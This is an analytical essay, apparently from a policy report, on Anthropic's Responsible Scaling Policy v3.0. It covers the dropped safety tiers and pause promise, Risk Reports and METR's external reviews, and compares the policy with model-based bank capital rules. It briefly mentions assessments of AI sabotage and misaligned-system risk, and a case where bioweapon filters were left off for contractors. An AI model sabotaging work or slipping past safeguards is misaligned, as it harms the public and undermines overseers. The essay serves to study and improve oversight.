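Anthropic's version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a developer gives up tiers. The company kept ASL-3 as a minimum and replaced most of what was above it.

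| | Before version 3.0 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing safeguards | ASL-3 for models that need it | ASL-3 or better for models that need it |
| Future safeguards | Higher levels, largely undefined | Recommendations for the whole industry, plus a roadmap of company goals |
| If safeguards aren't ready | An implied pause, with an escape clause | No general promise to pause |
| Public account of the risk | Mostly documents about single models | A Risk Report on all public models every three to six months |

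Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer whose models reach a threshold make a "strong argument" that the models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It doesn't promise to meet this standard unilaterally. Its own plans are in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it calls ambitious but achievable, though it isn't strictly bound to meet them. The goals include finding more jailbreaks with its own testers than outsiders find through its reward programme, and keeping central records of all critical AI development.

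Anthropic said it made the change because the evidence near a threshold had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

Anthropic's old promise to pause always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how that exception changed. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

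Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also retains part of the promise. The company commits to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model past its automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then need a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. This promise is narrow because a company rarely has clear evidence of what its rivals are about to do.

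### Should goals be achievable?

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argues that the old levels served too many purposes. They had to describe what would make AI safe worldwide, provide a framework for assessing risk in public, and push one company to improve its safeguards. The safeguards that would make AI safe may be far beyond what one company can build, and in his experience a goal that far out of reach doesn't motivate anyone. He says, for example, that he would run five kilometres faster if he were trying to beat his own record than if he were trying to beat the world record.

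His evidence is that Anthropic's work on jailbreak filters for ASL-3 had an urgency that its preparations for higher levels never had. Both examples come from Anthropic, and the filters, which succeeded, don't fully support the new method because Anthropic set the goal for them by asking what would make the risk low, and the answer happened to be achievable.

A company can also meet every achievable goal and still leave the risk too high. Suppose a model needs safeguards that stop 99 percent of misuse, but the company can only manage 90 percent. If it sets its goal at 90 percent, it will meet the goal and let through ten times as much misuse as it should. Anthropic's answer is to keep the higher requirement as a recommendation for the industry and to discuss the gap in its Risk Reports. That would inform people about the extra misuse but wouldn't by itself prevent it.

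The first roadmap goals were fairly easy to reach. By 2 April, less than six weeks after publishing them, Anthropic had launched its planned "moonshot" security research projects and finished an internal report on how better data retention could improve its safeguards. These steps are useful, but launching a project doesn't show that it will work. Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for carrying out the projects, which should be a better test.

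Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. Their main concern is that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger because it would have hurt Anthropic, and they don't expect a published admission of high risk to cause the same reaction. They also think Anthropic could have made more firm promises without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

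They still prefer the new policy to the likely alternatives. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and think that if it had invoked its escape clause instead, it would have had a reason to understate the risk it was adding. On balance, they think it is better for the company to be honest about a constraint than to retain a promise it won't keep.

Other critics were angrier. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment, but he regrets that people treat any loosening of a policy as dishonourable and wants them to judge each change on its merits.

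That is reasonable advice for judging whether the new policy is better, but following it would weaken every future promise. A voluntary commitment binds a company largely because people get angry when the company abandons it. If people consider only whether the latest version makes sense, a company can drop any promise that has become inconvenient, as long as it has a good argument for doing so.

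Karnofsky also says that no frontier company will pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI's hold on some of its Astra work in August 2026 partly tests this claim. It suggests that a tier can contribute to a short, partial pause, but not that a company would accept a long one.

### What the Risk Reports have shown

Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover all of its public models, and any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. The company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

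METR reviewed the part of the first report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 percent, they would all have chosen it.

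Five employees at first gave a different answer. Anthropic asked them what they had meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) found this claim inaccurate because one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but didn't think the report's evidence established this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the model having been public for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. The review found a factual error and assessed the report's evidence separately from its conclusion, as an external check should.

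The review was also slow, and METR wasn't fully independent. It began on 6 March and the report came out on 8 May, by which time Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the report didn't cover. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't ask for any redactions. The company now promises to restrict only confidential information in reviews that its policy requires.

The second report came out on 14 August 2026. In it, Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings, neither above "low", according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One of these, the rating for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, went from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported. The public would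 probably not have learned of the model from documents that accompany releases.

The other change concerned known chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters had been off for the contractors for eleven months. Anthropic hadn't noticed earlier, and it then downgraded its February assessment of itself.

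This case counts both for and against the new system. Anthropic found the gap and published it, even though it was embarrassing. But the filters are part of the floor the company promises to maintain, and they were off for a large group of users while it was assuring the public that the risk was very low. An auditor could have found the gap by checking whether the filters were running on each route to the model. That check is much simpler than assessing an argument about catastrophic risk, and it is possible because the company committed to a specific safeguard.

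Anthropic must commission a full external review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has redactions that stop outsiders from judging its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review but didn't for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). METR reviewed that report's section on automated research anyway.

The first trigger for external review depends on Anthropic's own decision that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Because the policy ties review to the capability of a particular model, an outsider couldn't be sure that a review was due even after the company told the US securities regulator in November that it considered the threshold met. A fixed rule, such as a review of every second report, would avoid this problem.

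### Leaving the tiers and dropping the pause

Anthropic changed its tiers and its promise to pause on the same day, so people can easily attribute the effects of one change to the other. A company can have either without the other. It could keep detailed tiers and promise only to announce which required safeguards are missing. Or it could scale its safeguards continuously and pause whenever the residual risk exceeds a fixed limit, like the one Britain's nuclear regulator uses.

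Anthropic was under pressure not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, mainly because of the pause. Admitting a crossing would have been much easier if Anthropic had instead had to publish a list of missing safeguards. The accusations of broken promises are also mostly about the pause.

By leaving the tiers, Anthropic also stopped specifying safeguards for two levels beyond its current models, though this lost little because it had never clearly defined ASL-4. It also removed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, which its models were approaching, so it no longer has to explain how it has dealt with misalignment risks at that point. The remaining threshold is much higher, so this change, which was unrelated to the pause, did weaken Anthropic's commitments.

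Publishing more about the risks didn't require either change. Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and one on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, both while the old levels were still in force. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the evidence in a revised version of the second report as generally clear. Karnofsky does argue that keeping the old requirements alongside the roadmap would have given staff two incompatible plans for what to build next. That is a good reason to drop unreachable requirements, but Anthropic could still have set achievable ones for each tier.

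Anthropic's rewrite also kept capability thresholds, each with its own planned measures, instead of introducing continuous safeguards. The biggest change was that Anthropic replaced its plan to write rules for the higher levels with a standard, the "strong argument". The experience since February is therefore better evidence about rules and standards than about tiered and continuous safeguards.

### Banks that rated their own loans

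Banking regulators replaced coarse categories with something close to continuous scaling. Under the first Basel accord, an international agreement from 1988, a bank generally needed at least €8 million of capital for every €100 million it lent to companies. The requirement was the same however likely a company was to repay, so banks had a reason to prefer riskier loans, which pay more interest. The second accord let banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of default, and a formula turned that estimate into a capital requirement that rose smoothly with risk.

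Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the change in Germany, where it began in 2007, in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). Banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, so the researchers could compare loans under both systems at the same bank and at the same time. This rules out many other explanations, such as the financial crisis.

The banks' models systematically understated risk. In a 2016 version of the study, default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the models had predicted. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often than those under the old one, yet banks had to hold less capital against them. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. The understatement was larger at banks that had more to gain from it.

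Even a small understatement can greatly reduce the capital a bank must hold. The table applies the accord's formula to a typical €100 million company loan. The last column adds the "output floor" that regulators agreed on in 2017, which requires a bank's total under its own models to be at least 72.5 percent of the total under the standard method. The floor applies to all of a bank's assets together, so the table assumes that every asset resembles this loan and that the standard method requires €8 million of capital for the loan.

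| Stated chance of default per year | Capital from the formula | Capital with the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €7.4 million | €7.4 million |
| 0.5% | €5.6 million | €5.8 million |
| 0.1% | €2.4 million | €5.8 million |

A bank that reports a true risk of 1 percent as 0.5 percent saves €1.8 million without the floor and €1.6 million with it. If it reports 0.1 percent, the floor cuts the saving from €5 million to €1.6 million. A floor therefore limits the damage from a wildly low estimate but does little about a slightly low one. A minimum set of safeguards would have the same effect for an AI model whose other safeguards depend on its estimated risk.

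AI developers would find it easier than banks to understate risk without anyone noticing. If a bank has 10,000 loans and says each has a 1 percent chance of default a year, it should see about 100 defaults a year, and 200 would be a clear warning. A developer that puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 could be wrong by a factor of ten, and many years would probably pass without any evidence of the error. Supervisors also have to approve a bank's risk models before it can use them, while no regulator approves Anthropic's risk estimates.

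On the other hand, Anthropic gains less from a low risk estimate than a bank does. A bank's capital requirement falls automatically with its estimate, whereas Anthropic's current policy no longer implies a pause if the risk is high. A developer that used estimated risk to set the strength of its filters and monitoring would be much more like a bank, because each reduction in the estimate would save it money.

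The comparison also doesn't show that capability tiers would solve the problem. The old banking categories were hard to manipulate because anyone could see whether a borrower was a company or a government. It is harder to tell whether a model would significantly help a novice make a weapon, so a developer can bias that judgement in its own favour too. To make a tier as hard to manipulate as the banking categories, regulators would have to base it on something outsiders can easily check, such as the computation used in training, and accept that it measures danger only roughly.
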